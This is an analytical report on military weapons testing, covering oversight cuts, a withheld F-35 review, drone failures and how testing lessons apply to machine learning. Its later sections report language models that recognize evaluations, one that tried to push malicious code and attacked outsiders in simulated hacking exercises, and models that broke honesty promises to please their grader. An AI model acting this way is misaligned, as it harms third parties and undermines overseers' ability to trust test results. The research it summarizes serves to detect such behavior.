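The number of programs under the office's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. (The watchdog group POGO gives different totals, 251 and 152.) Some of the removed programs had ended or merged, and the office decided that it no longer needed to watch others. Even with the shorter list, the number of programs per authorized civilian position rose from about two (265 ÷ 126) to almost six (173 ÷ 30), or to about four if the office actually has 45 positions.

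Staff told GAO that they had to cover more programs, including some in fields they did not know well. Breaking Defense reported that electronic warfare was one of the gaps. When contractor support stopped, staff also lost access for about two months to a central collection of test data that a nonprofit research institute managed for the office. A letter to Hegseth from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) quotes GAO's finding that the office had also lost senior civilians who could deal with military leaders on more equal terms.

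The office also does not oversee most of the programs on a faster route to production, known as the middle tier of acquisition. In fiscal 2024 it received $10.6 million to oversee more of them (Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*). By February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of about 110. GAO also raised the concern that the services might be using this route to avoid operational tests.

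GAO warns that troops may receive weapons with undocumented faults. This warning relies heavily on interviews with the office's remaining staff, who might benefit if the office were larger. Still, a fault that nobody has looked for may take years to appear, so waiting for proof would be risky.

DOT&E has continued to publish bad news. In March 2026 it reported that none of the newest F-35s delivered to the US services was ready for combat. It also issued 28 evaluations of individual systems for fiscal 2025, but in ten of them it lacked the data to assess the system fully. Hegseth's cuts may not be to blame, since he ordered them only four months before that fiscal year ended. DOT&E says it plans to study the effects of recent cuts to the wider testing workforce.

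Congress responded with Section 904 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which requires the Secretary to request enough money for the office to carry out its legal duties. According to Responsible Statecraft, the administration still proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds for fiscal 2027. In August 2026, Warren and Norcross wrote that the Pentagon had not yet given Congress the legally required analysis of the cuts.

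### The withheld F-35 review

GAO works for Congress, so the Secretary of Defense cannot cut its staff. But the Pentagon can restrict the publication of information it gives GAO's auditors. GAO completed its annual review of F-35 production and modernization on June 25, 2026, and disclosed in July that the Pentagon had restricted publication, leaving only the title public.

The Pentagon decided that the Government Accountability Office's (GAO) review of the F-35 contained "controlled unclassified information." Allison (2026) explains in *Britain has not seen suppressed American F-35 report* that this label restricts who may receive a document but does not make it classified. Jon Ludwigson, the GAO director who supervised the review, said in the South China Morning Post's *Pentagon blocks review of F-35 project for first time* (2026) that this had not happened to any of the agency's F-35 acquisition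 reviews since the annual series began in 2005.

The four congressional defense committees did receive the review, so the lawmakers most responsible for the program can still act on it. The Pentagon also hasn't tried to hide every embarrassing finding. It let GAO publish a highly critical report on F-35 readiness two weeks earlier, and another on missing spare parts, GAO's *F-35 Program*, on November 9. But it declined to comment on the label, and American Machinist's *Pentagon Blocks Release of F-35 Report* noted that the Pentagon had not said what information needed protection. Outsiders therefore cannot tell why it withheld the whole review instead of removing the sensitive parts.

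The delay in publishing the review also affects countries that buy the F-35. In September, a British minister told Parliament that his ministry had not seen the review. Canada's defense department would not say whether it had received a copy, according to *Reports outline litany of F-35 problems, but is RCAF paying attention?* (Pugliese, 2026). The review was still unpublished in early November. The most recent public edition, from 2025, showed that all 110 jets delivered in 2024 were late, by an average of 238 days.

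### What secrecy protects and what it costs

On July 30, 2026, the operational test office removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports. Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, which relays a Bloomberg story, says the office's director, Amy Henninger, ordered the removal. The reports are now on a network that requires a military identity card. The Pentagon argued that an adversary could use AI to combine scattered unclassified facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles."

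The argument for restricting test results is serious. Suppose one report shows that a software version cannot recognize a particular radar, a second lists the squadrons that use that version, and a third gives the date of the repair. Each may seem harmless, but an enemy who combined them would know which jets to attack and until when. AI makes it much easier to find and combine such reports.

The argument is much weaker for old reports, because foreign intelligence services have had years to copy them. POGO found that the files were still on the Pentagon's website on August 17 for anyone who knew the addresses, and it has since published an archive of links. The law also requires the office to give Congress an unclassified annual report with no distribution controls, and POGO says another statute requires the Pentagon to post such reports online.

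Sharing test results with Congress but not the public still lets GAO catch errors. In the Navy's Aegis tests, GAO found that the test office itself had overstated how well a simulation matched events at sea. But withholding results from the public excludes people whom nobody thought to consult, such as Skeel and Wright, who had no official role in the programs they analyzed. After GAO published its account of the Patriot's clock error, Skeel explained why that error alone could not have caused the miss. Wright used published data and video to show how easy the missile defense decoys were to recognize.

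The Pentagon could protect most of what an enemy would want by withholding specific weaknesses, such as the frequencies at which a radar fails, until developers have fixed them. Late deliveries, unfinished tests and the number of regressions are much less useful for planning an attack, and outsiders need them to judge whether production is running ahead of testing. Readiness rates are a harder case because they indicate how many jets an enemy would face. But GAO published the F-35's rates in June 2026, while the United States was still counting its aircraft losses from the war with Iran.

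## Early test and field failures of AI-enabled weapons

The public knows much less about the testing of weapons sold as autonomous or AI-enabled than about the testing of the F-35. Most reports of their failures in 2025 and 2026 come from leaked documents, unnamed witnesses and the makers' replies. The reported causes are mostly faults in ordinary software or mechanical parts, and radio jamming. Few of the cases clearly involve machine learning.

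### Drone boats off California

The US Navy wants boats that can travel in groups without a crew or a remote pilot. In May 2025 it tried to launch 30 of them with Lattice, autonomy software from the startup Anduril. The boats rejected their inputs and stopped, according to a Wall Street Journal article excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reported that more than a dozen boats idled and that crews were still towing boats to shore at nine the next morning.

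A dozen boats stopping at once obstruct everyone else in the exercise, even though stopping is sensible when a single boat gets a command it cannot use. The A400M had a similar problem because its engine protection was designed for a fault in only one engine.

In a follow-up report, four sailors wrote that Anduril had misguided the military. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software configuration was corrected and checked immediately. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, and Anduril said it had fixed a software fault before testing resumed. Neither explained publicly why the boats rejected their inputs. The word "configuration" is weak evidence that the cause was wrong settings rather than a badly trained model.

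Two more accidents that summer involved boats from BlackSea Technologies. Jeans, a Reuters reporter, writes that one of the boats suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. Rescuers got him out, and he declined medical attention. Weeks later, in July, a boat stalled during a demonstration. While officials tried to fix a software fault, another boat ran into its side and vaulted over the deck. BlackSea made one of the two boats, and its rival Saronic made the other.

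An anonymous source with direct knowledge told Jeans that both accidents resulted from software failures combined with human error. The problems included breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and the separate autonomy software. Each program might have passed its tests alone. The article does not specify which messages failed, what people did wrong, or whether the moving boat failed to detect the stalled one or detected it and did not turn.

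The Navy and both boat makers declined to comment. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that had acquired technology for the tests, indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the boats. L3Harris said it stood behind its product's safety. The Pentagon did not say why the contract was paused, so the pause does not prove that L3Harris was at fault.

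GAO examined the Navy's autonomous systems in a classified report in 2025. In an unclassified version released in June 2026, it called for a better development process, according to *US Navy must improve process for developing autonomous systems, watchdog says* (Ceder, 2026).

### Anduril's drones in tests and in Ukraine

Anduril's Altius is a winged surveillance drone that can also carry explosives. In November 2025 an Air Force plane released one over Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, and it nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground. A second Altius spiraled down in a separate test soon afterwards. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* cites an Air Force test summary for both crashes but gives no cause for either.

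An Anduril spokesperson said the failures Reuters had documented were isolated examples among hundreds of tests, and that the Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours. Reuters could not find out how many Altius flights had failed. Two failures would be a rate of 10 percent in 20 flights, but half a percent in 400. The failure rate cannot be worked out from total flight time, because drones that crash early add little to it.

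The company's other troubled drone, the Ghost, looks like a miniature helicopter and does reconnaissance. Anduril sent about 40 to Ukraine early in the war, where they struggled against Russian electronic warfare. According to one of Reuters' sources, the company had misunderstood how terrain and satellite navigation jamming could disrupt flight plans. Anduril answered that everyone had trouble with jamming at first. It redesigned the drone, and the new Ghost X reached Ukraine in December 2023. During an Army exercise in Germany in January 2025, a Ghost X spun out of control and crash-landed near soldiers. Anduril blamed a rotor problem, which it said it had fixed.

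Ukraine's security service found that Altius drones crashed and missed their targets, and Ukrainian forces stopped using them in 2024, according to TechCrunch's *Anduril's autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports*. But Britain's defense ministry told Reuters that the Ukrainian Navy was satisfied with a later batch, which an international fund had paid for. Both accounts could be true, since the users were different and the drones may have been too. Ukraine's armed forces declined to comment, citing secrecy laws.

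Some of Anduril's mishaps were mechanical. In August 2025, a nail damaged the engine of the Fury, its uncrewed fighter jet, during a ground test. Anduril said the nail came from a temporary test instrument. In 2026, a rocket motor exploded at its Mississippi test site, and the company called the event routine (Popa, 2026, *Anduril rocket motor explodes at Mississippi test site*).

### The drone wingman's autopilot

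The best-explained failure involved the Fury's competitor, the YFQ-42A. General Atomics builds the YFQ-42A for the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft program, which is developing uncrewed jets to fly alongside crewed fighters. On April 6, 2026, one crashed shortly after takeoff in the California desert. The crash destroyed the aircraft but injured nobody. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributed the crash to the autopilot miscalculating the aircraft's weight and center of gravity.

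An autopilot needs these figures to know how far to move the control surfaces. Suppose a 4,000-kilogram aircraft has its center of gravity 10 centimeters behind the point that the software assumes. Its weight then tends to pitch the nose up with an unexpected turning force of about

4,000 × 9.8 × 0.1 ≈ 3,900 newton-meters.

The error is most dangerous just after takeoff, when the aircraft is slow and has little height in which to recover. The aerodynamic force on a control surface grows with the square of the speed, so at half the speed the autopilot has only a quarter of the force to correct the mistake.

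General Atomics' president told Aviation Week that the fault was in a newly designed, high-performance autopilot (*General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*). According to the published explanation, then, this was a failure of ordinary flight-control software, which is separate from the aircraft's autonomy software. In June the Air Force gave Anduril and General Atomics production contracts and had six other companies compete to develop the autonomy software (Novelly, 2026, *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*).

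### Where learned software was at work

An AI dogfighting program from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, easily beat a human pilot in simulation. DARPA then put the program in a real aircraft with a test pilot on board who could switch it off. According to Josh Wallin, a researcher quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, many of the new maneuvers that had excited the developers gave test pilots reason to end the test at once.

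The learned behavior itself caused the problem. But Wallin's account does not show whether the maneuvers were dangerous or only unfamiliar, and he does not say how many flights there were. When a pilot switches off the software after a few seconds, no one learns whether the maneuver would have worked.

The deadliest reported case occurred on July 6, 2026, when a Russian drone exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and killed three civilians. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, Ukrainian experts believe nobody was controlling it. The drone had a camera but no antenna, and none of the roughly six drones in its group was transmitting radio signals. The investigators found small Nvidia computers in drones from the attacks. They said the code showed which targets the drone had been trained to recognize.

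The experts think an operator chose the gas station and left the drone to find a target there, such as a propane tank. The Insider, a Russian news site, reports that the drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded before reaching a target. The fault may therefore have been in navigation or steering, not in target recognition. Even perfect recognition might not have saved anyone, because the operator had sent an explosive drone to a gas station where there were civilians.

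Reporters saw and photographed two of the drones, so the evidence is stronger than for most battlefield claims. But neither was the drone that killed the three people, and the technical findings come from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia. Meduza's account includes no Russian reply. Analysts believe the three deaths were the first Russia caused without a human making the final decision, according to Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026).

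Critics have also linked AI targeting to a strike on a school in Minab during the American war with Iran (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*). Their concern is reasonable, but it is not evidence that a model picked the school.

### Sorting the causes

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news of AI incidents. OECD's *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025), whose summary is AI-generated, attributes the boat accidents to AI failures. OECD's *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat* (2025) labels Anduril's crashes the same way because the drones are AI systems. That reasoning would also count a crash caused by a broken rotor as an AI failure.

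| Incident | Best-supported cause | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Idling boats, May 2025 | Ordinary software or its settings | Fair: the sailors' report and Anduril's reply both point to software |
| Capsizing and collision, 2025 | Software, communication between programs, and human error | Weak: one anonymous source |
| Altius crashes, November 2025 | Unknown | Good for the crashes, none for the cause |
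| Early Ghosts in Ukraine | Jamming | Good: users' complaints and Anduril's reply largely agree |
| Ghost X crash, January 2025 | Hardware | Fair: Anduril's word, with a video of the spin |
| YFQ-42A crash, April 2026 | Ordinary software | Good: a joint review by the Air Force and the maker |
| Dogfighting tests | Learned behavior that pilots would not accept | Fair: one researcher's account |
| Zaporizhzhia strike, July 2026 | Unknown, possibly navigation | Fair for autonomy, weak for the cause |

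A trained model could still have contributed to some of the unexplained failures. An engineer would need the logs to tell whether one did, but the military services and companies have not published them.

### The argument for failing early and often

Anduril acknowledges in a blog post that its weapons often fail tests: "We do fail … a lot" (Chomsky, *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*). The company says that more than 200 engineers run thousands of tests a year, and that a useful weapon now is better than a perfect one too late. In an interview with Albergotti (2025, *Anduril CEO*), its chief executive, Brian Schimpf, blamed the bad publicity on established contractors "fighting dirty."

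Cheap tests can be run often enough to find faults that a few tests would probably miss. If a fault appears in one flight out of 20, ten flights have only a 40 percent chance of revealing it (1 − 0.95¹⁰), but 100 flights have a 99 percent chance. A company that can afford to lose drones can also deliberately test them under jamming, in bad weather and with damaged parts.

Newspapers reported that an AI drone had "killed" its operator in an Air Force simulation. The Air Force said there had been no such simulation. In *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, Wood (2023) argues that such a simulation would have been a good test, because it would have revealed a dangerous fault before anybody used the drone. He adds that engineers who expect punishment for failures will hide them.

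Supporters also point to the CORONA spy satellites, which failed 12 times before one returned film, according to The Daily Wire's *Crashed Drones From Defense Startup Highlight American Ingenuity, Not Failure*. But people remember CORONA because it eventually worked. The Sergeant York also failed many tests, and it never became good enough. Both successful and unsuccessful programs can have many early failures, so it matters what the developer and buyer do after each one.

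Buyers learn of a fault only if someone records it and tells them. The Navy and Air Force recorded the boat and Altius failures, though outsiders learned of them through journalists. Anduril did not publicly disclose the engine damage to the Fury. Its founder, Palmer Luckey, told reporters in September 2025 that the first flight was late because of the rigors of Air Force ground testing. The Air Force may have known about the damage, but other customers have less access to American test records. One of them, Taiwan's army, received 131 Anduril drones in 2025.

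The developer then has to test the repair under the conditions that caused the failure. Anduril says it found a software fault that made an Altius launch tube recoil dangerously, fixed it, and flew the drone successfully two days later. One successful flight still leaves an upper bound of 95 percent on the failure rate, by the formula for trials without a failure. The evidence for the Ghost X is better. Anduril says 13 Army units flew it for more than 1,200 hours in a year and one brigade made nearly 400 flights, but it did not say how many of these flights ended in a crash.

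Purchases also have to depend on test results. On the day of the Altius demonstration at Eglin, the Pentagon announced that it would buy up to $50 million more of the drones as part of a contract for testing, training and support. Earlier tests may have justified the order, but that day's crash could hardly have influenced it. The pause in L3Harris's contract looks more like a response to a failure.

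Finally, the tests must not endanger people who have not agreed to the risk and cannot protect themselves from it. The YFQ-42A's tests met this condition, and Air Force Colonel Timothy Helfrich told Breaking Defense that the response to its crash vindicated accepting "test risk instead of operational risk." The boat trials did not fully meet it, since one accident threw a captain into the sea. TechCrunch reported that a test of Anduril's Anvil interceptor drone started a 22-acre fire. If Ukraine is right that Russia has been trying out autonomous drones on Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, those tests fail the condition completely.

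Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, supports continuous testing but has warned that competition with China could push the military to field systems too early. Failures would then happen in battle, where they do more harm and are harder to study than in testing.

### Cases in which quick correction worked

The V-BAT, a reconnaissance drone from the American company Shield AI, is the clearest success. Jamming had defeated many American drones in Ukraine. Fortune (2025) reported that Shield AI spent eight months of 2024 changing the V-BAT, which then passed Ukraine's jamming tests. By the company's count, the drones flew more than 35 missions in 2025 and identified more than 200 Russian targets. Passing the tests is stronger evidence than the target count, because Ukraine set the test conditions and needed the drone to work.

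The YFQ-42A returned to flight after 45 days, with the cause of the crash known and its software changed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* confirms that the Air Force took part in the review. *Anduril's YFQ-44A CCA makes first flight* (Cushman) reports that the Fury first flew on October 31, 2025, 556 days after development began. *First Anduril YFQ-44A rolls off production line for US CCA program* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the first production aircraft followed in July 2026. These dates are evidence of fast development, but they don't yet show that the aircraft can fight.

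The Navy has continued with drone boats, and one of its medium-sized uncrewed vessels was on its first deployment in October 2026 (Seck, 2026, *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys*). The Maritime Executive's *Prototype Warfare* reported that seven companies had begun testing uncrewed vessels at sea that summer. The shipbuilder HII had already delivered two small autonomous boats, which completed sea tests, including government-led assessments of their autonomy and trials in degraded conditions. MarineLink's *Romulus USV Passes Critical Military Test* (2026), which relays HII's announcement, does not give the number of failures or hours at sea. Two boats are also a much easier test of group behavior than the 30 that the Navy tried to launch in May 2025.

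## Which causes carry over to machine-learning systems

Most of the explained failures of AI-enabled weapons in 2025 and 2026 came from ordinary software, hardware or jamming, so the older cases apply directly to large parts of these weapons. The trained part needs a separate check because nobody wrote the rules it follows. Armed forces publish few tests of it, and the best public evidence comes from research on radar images and from tests of language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants.

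| Cause | Earlier example | Trained software |
|---|---|---|
| Use outside the tested conditions | Patriot at Dhahran | Carries over, and the limits are harder to calculate |
| Updates that break working functions | F-35 | Carries over, though retesting is often cheaper |
| Tests arranged in advance | Missile defense | Changes, because some models recognize tests |
| Meeting the specification but not the mission | Sergeant York | Changes, because training can favor the wrong goal |
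| Weak human oversight | Patriot shootdowns of 2003 | Carries over |
| Wrong setup or missing data | A400M | Carries over |
| Schedule pressure and lost information | Sergeant York | Carries over, because the cause lies in institutions |
| One wrong number or instruction | Patriot's clock | Does not apply inside the trained part, but does to the code around it |

### Recognizing vehicles by the ground around them

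The Patriot at Dhahran failed after running for longer than anyone had tested. Trained software also has limits, but they depend on its training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses the term "distribution shift" for cases where the data in use follow a different statistical pattern from the training data, so developers can no longer rely on the assumptions behind the model.

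*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) measured how a change of location affects a network that identifies vehicles in radar images. The network learned 40 types of civilian vehicle from images taken on sandstone and bare soil. It correctly identified 96.8 percent of new images from those places, but only 22.8 percent of images from factory, urban and woodland sites. Guessing would score 2.5 percent, so the network had learned something about the vehicles. Telling 40 similar vehicles apart is also harder than telling a tank from a truck. Still, a buyer who saw only the first figure would greatly overestimate the network's accuracy at the other sites.

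The background caused part of the loss in accuracy. When Shaya trained the network on images with the vehicle blanked out, it still identified 75.6 percent of the vehicles at the training sites from the ground around them, but only 6.9 percent at the new sites. Hiding the background and leaving the vehicle visible raised accuracy at the new sites to 30.8 percent, which recovered only a small part of the loss. The visible square around each vehicle still contained some ground, so the background may have caused more of the loss than this comparison suggests.

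The same weakness affects military images. On a standard collection of images of ten military vehicle types, the network scored 99.1 percent, and it still scored 73.3 percent with the vehicle blanked out. Researchers had warned about this collection in 2004, yet it remained the main benchmark. Its backgrounds, like the bright balloons in the missile defense tests, provide a clue that an enemy would not.

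Engineers could have calculated from the Patriot's clock error that it would lose track of Scuds after running for about 20 hours. There is no comparable formula for a neural network, so testers have to measure its limits. Shaya measured them for the angle at which a radar looks down. Networks trained at a single angle scored 83 to 89 percent at that angle. The average fell to 57 percent when the test angle was 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, and to 26 percent at 45 degrees. Testers could put measurements like these in a manual, but only if someone thinks to test the angle.

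A classifier can also become unreliable because its targets are rarer in use than in testing. Suppose it detects 95 percent of tanks and mistakes 5 percent of other vehicles for tanks. If half the test vehicles are tanks, 95 percent of its alarms are correct. If only one vehicle in 100 on a real road is a tank, the share of correct alarms is

0.95 × 0.01 ÷ (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 16 percent.

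The classifier still recognizes both kinds of vehicle as well as it did before, but most of its alarms are now false. Patriot batteries in 2003 had a similar problem, because friendly flights vastly outnumbered enemy missiles.

One partial remedy is to monitor a model in use and raise an alarm when its inputs start to differ from its training data. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) points out that the speed of the alarm matters as well as its accuracy. If a monitor needs 200 images and a drone takes two per second, the warning comes after 100 seconds, while the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had only about a minute to act.

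### Updates that make some tasks worse

In the F-35, repairing one function could break another that shared its data or computer time. Retraining a neural network can have the same effect because many tasks depend on the same internal numbers. Programmers can at least try to list the functions that a change to ordinary code might affect, but they cannot do this for a neural network.

In Shaya's radar experiments, a network identified 22.4 percent of the vehicles when no vehicle type had training images within 45 degrees of the test angle. Adding images at the test angle for most types cut accuracy on the remaining types to 9.0 percent. The network assigned most images of those remaining types to types it had seen at that angle. An air force that collected new images of most enemy vehicles could therefore become worse at recognizing the rest.

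Language models also regress. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes outside tests of an OpenAI model. With separate biological safety filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests about evading biological screening, although earlier OpenAI models had refused them. SecureBio received access on October 26 and reported preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused every request in the test. Variants with the full safeguards had refused such requests throughout, so the regression was in one layer of protection.

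The repair took days, while work on the F-35's version 30R08 took years. That speed is an advantage, although repeating SecureBio's test was also much easier than flying a fighter against a radar.

An average score can improve even when a new version does worse on some targets. Suppose an old classifier gets 900 out of 1,000 images right and a new one gets 920. The new version may have corrected 60 mistakes and introduced 40 others. If those 40 are all images of ambulances, the update is dangerous even though the average improved. Testers therefore need to compare the two versions image by image and report the results for each kind of target.

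### Models that recognize a test

The Aegis crews of the 1980s could work out the direction of a test attack from notices and safety rules. Some language models now draw similar conclusions about their own tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about how it will be graded or monitored. OpenAI says that metagaming is not harmful in itself, but that a model needs it to get around some safeguards.

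The best evidence on how this affects test results comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In July 2026, during one of the institute's hacking tests, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) then tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with an authorized target, and recorded whether the models attacked anyone else.

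Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, compared with 32 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 1 percent for Anthropic's later Opus 5. Mythos 5 suspected that the exercise was a test of its conduct in only 2 percent of runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. The researchers could not say how much of the improvement came from better behavior and how much from recognizing the test.

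A simple model shows why the two are hard to separate. Suppose a model never misbehaves in tests it recognizes. Then

misconduct in tests = misconduct when unaware × share of tests not recognized.

If a model's rate is 30 percent when it is unaware of being tested and zero when it is aware, and it recognizes nine tests in ten, testers will measure 3 percent. For recognition alone to explain the fall from 60 percent to 1 percent, Opus 5 would have to recognize about 98 percent of the exercises. If it recognized fewer, something else must have improved. But testers can count only the recognition that a model writes down or reports when asked, so they may undercount the exercises it recognizes.

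Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or awareness explains the newer models' results, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). One point in favor of training is that Opus 5 mostly cited harm or lack of permission as its reason for stopping. Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account.

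A model that recognizes a test can also look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89 percent of its runs that the results it was receiving were fake, so it may have attacked because it thought nobody could get hurt. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model exceeded its authority in 0 percent of cases when OpenAI tested for that behavior. The scenarios differed, so both results may be correct, but each alone would give a buyer a very different impression of the model. OpenAI cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

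According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

A radar classifier is very unlikely to recognize a test, because nothing in its training gives it a concept of being tested. It can still score well by using clues that exist only in the test images. The remedy is similar for classifiers and language models. Planners need to remove whatever distinguishes the test from real use. This is harder with a language model, because it may detect a clue that the planners missed.

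### Satisfying the grader instead of the user

Ford had good reason to focus on the Sergeant York's contract specifications, even where they did not help protect tanks. In reinforcement learning, the specification is replaced by an automated grader that scores a model's attempts, and training strengthens whatever earns high scores. A model may learn to do what its developers want or to do whatever the grader rewards, and the two behaviors look identical as long as the grader rewards the right thing.

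Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, devised a way to test whether a model acts on what it believes its grader rewards or on what it believes its developer's leadership prefers. They trained two copies of an OpenAI model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest. Because the copies started out identical, a difference in their behavior would show the effect of these beliefs.

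| Version of the model | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each figure comes from about 300 runs. The late version usually did what it believed the grader wanted, even when this conflicted with what it believed OpenAI's leadership wanted.

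The experiment used versions without safety training, so the percentages do not describe the product OpenAI sold. But more training of the same kind made the model more sensitive to the grader, though the trend was stronger in some tasks than in others. This is a reason to expect the problem in other systems that learn this way.

Ford's engineers knew they were building to a contract, and the Army could read it, but nobody can find a model's goal by reading its code. If the final test uses the same kind of grader as the training, testers cannot tell from a high score whether a model is useful or has learned to please graders. They need a measure that the developers did not train on, such as whether the tanks survived.

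This evidence doesn't apply well to a classifier trained on labeled images, because the experiment concerns models that have beliefs about their grader. It applies better to DARPA's dogfighting software, because that software learned in simulation maneuvers that test pilots then rejected.

### People who follow the computer's advice

The Patriot crews of 2003 were trained to trust their system. Two experiments suggest that people without such training also defer to AI advice in military decisions, though how much they defer varies with what they know about AI.

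*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) reports two studies with more than 500 participants in total. Participants saw a rapid series of aerial images, each marked as showing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark. Participants said whether it showed enemies or civilians, heard a robot agree or disagree, and could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot's opinions were random, but participants changed their answer in most cases when it disagreed, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, no better than guessing.

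Participants saw the images so briefly that they had good reason to doubt themselves. It is sensible to take advice from an adviser that probably saw more, and nobody told them that this adviser was guessing. They were also not trained operators, and no lives were at stake. Still, a real operator may know just as little about whether the system's advice is reliable in the conditions that day.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this overreliance leveled off among those who knew most. The study compared different people, so it does not prove that a short course would cause overtrust, but it gives some support to Hawley's case for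 longer training of Patriot crews.

Questioning an AI system may help less than operators expect, because a good answer is weak evidence of what the system will do during a task. In a reconstruction of the July incident, Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of seven models frequently continued an attack in situations where, when asked separately, they said the attack would harm real people.

### Deadlines and incomplete reports

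The Army bought the first Sergeant York guns partly because a favorable price was about to expire. It would have had the same reason to hurry if the gun's computer had used a neural network, because the incentives came from the contract, the budget and the careers of the people involved. Information also gets lost for institutional reasons, such as who summarizes the test results, and better software does not change those reasons.

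AI companies face similar pressures. SecureBio first received access to GPT-6.2 Astra only 22 days before OpenAI released the model. In Fortune (2026), two Stanford researchers complained that the system card for GPT-6 Astra gave almost no details of one internal test and omitted the number of questions. Without that number, readers cannot calculate how uncertain the score is. The Army's vague data sheet on the Sergeant York caused a similar problem.

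OpenAI corrects its published record through a dated list of changes to the card. In September 2026, it used the list to announce that it had misconfigured some medical tests and revised the scores. A similar public list would have helped members of Congress who relied on the Army's data sheets.

As with other software, a later update can undo some of the harm of starting production too early, unless the new model needs a faster computer or another camera.

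### No line of code to correct

Once engineers understood the Patriot's timekeeping error, they could correct the code and check the arithmetic. The U.S. National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) explains why this is much harder with a neural network. The network's behavior depends on up to billions of numbers set by training, so an auditor cannot judge its safety by reading the code. Developers can add examples of a failure to the training data and retrain, but they need new tests to find out whether the network has learned the general point or only those examples.

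Machine-learning systems also lack a complete specification. "Identify tanks" is a clear instruction to a soldier, but nobody can specify every pattern of pixels that counts as a tank. Testers have to compare the network's answers with labeled examples and hope that those examples resemble what the network will encounter in use. Older weapons had the same problem to a lesser degree, because requirements written in ordinary language have always been imprecise.

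All copies of a program share its faults, as the F-22 failures over the Pacific showed. Buying several different networks gives less protection than one might expect. The National Academies report notes that an image altered to deceive one network often deceives others trained on different data. If three networks erred independently, each on 10 percent of images, all three would be wrong on only one image in 1,000. But suppose an enemy finds an image that deceives the first network and has a 70 percent chance of deceiving each of the others. If the second and third err independently of each other, there is a 49 percent chance (0.7²) that all three will be wrong.

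An enemy who searches for mistakes also undermines random testing. Suppose one camouflage pattern in 10,000 causes a classifier to make a mistake. A test with 300 random patterns has only a 3 percent chance of including one (1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰). An enemy who captures the weapon and tries 50,000 patterns on its software has a better than 99 percent chance of finding one. Older weapons faced deception too, such as chaff and decoys, but their designers could usually explain why a trick worked. A change that causes a network to make a mistake may be too small for a person to notice. Training on altered images can reduce this weakness, though an enemy may find alterations the developers did not think of.

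### Cheap trials and searchable logs

Developers can test many machine-learning systems far more often than officials could test missile defenses, which had 20 intercept tests in 24 years. A classifier can process thousands of stored images in an afternoon. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra on more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks, and it received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as the previous model. If a run of that size had no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 0.006 percent (3 ÷ 54,000).

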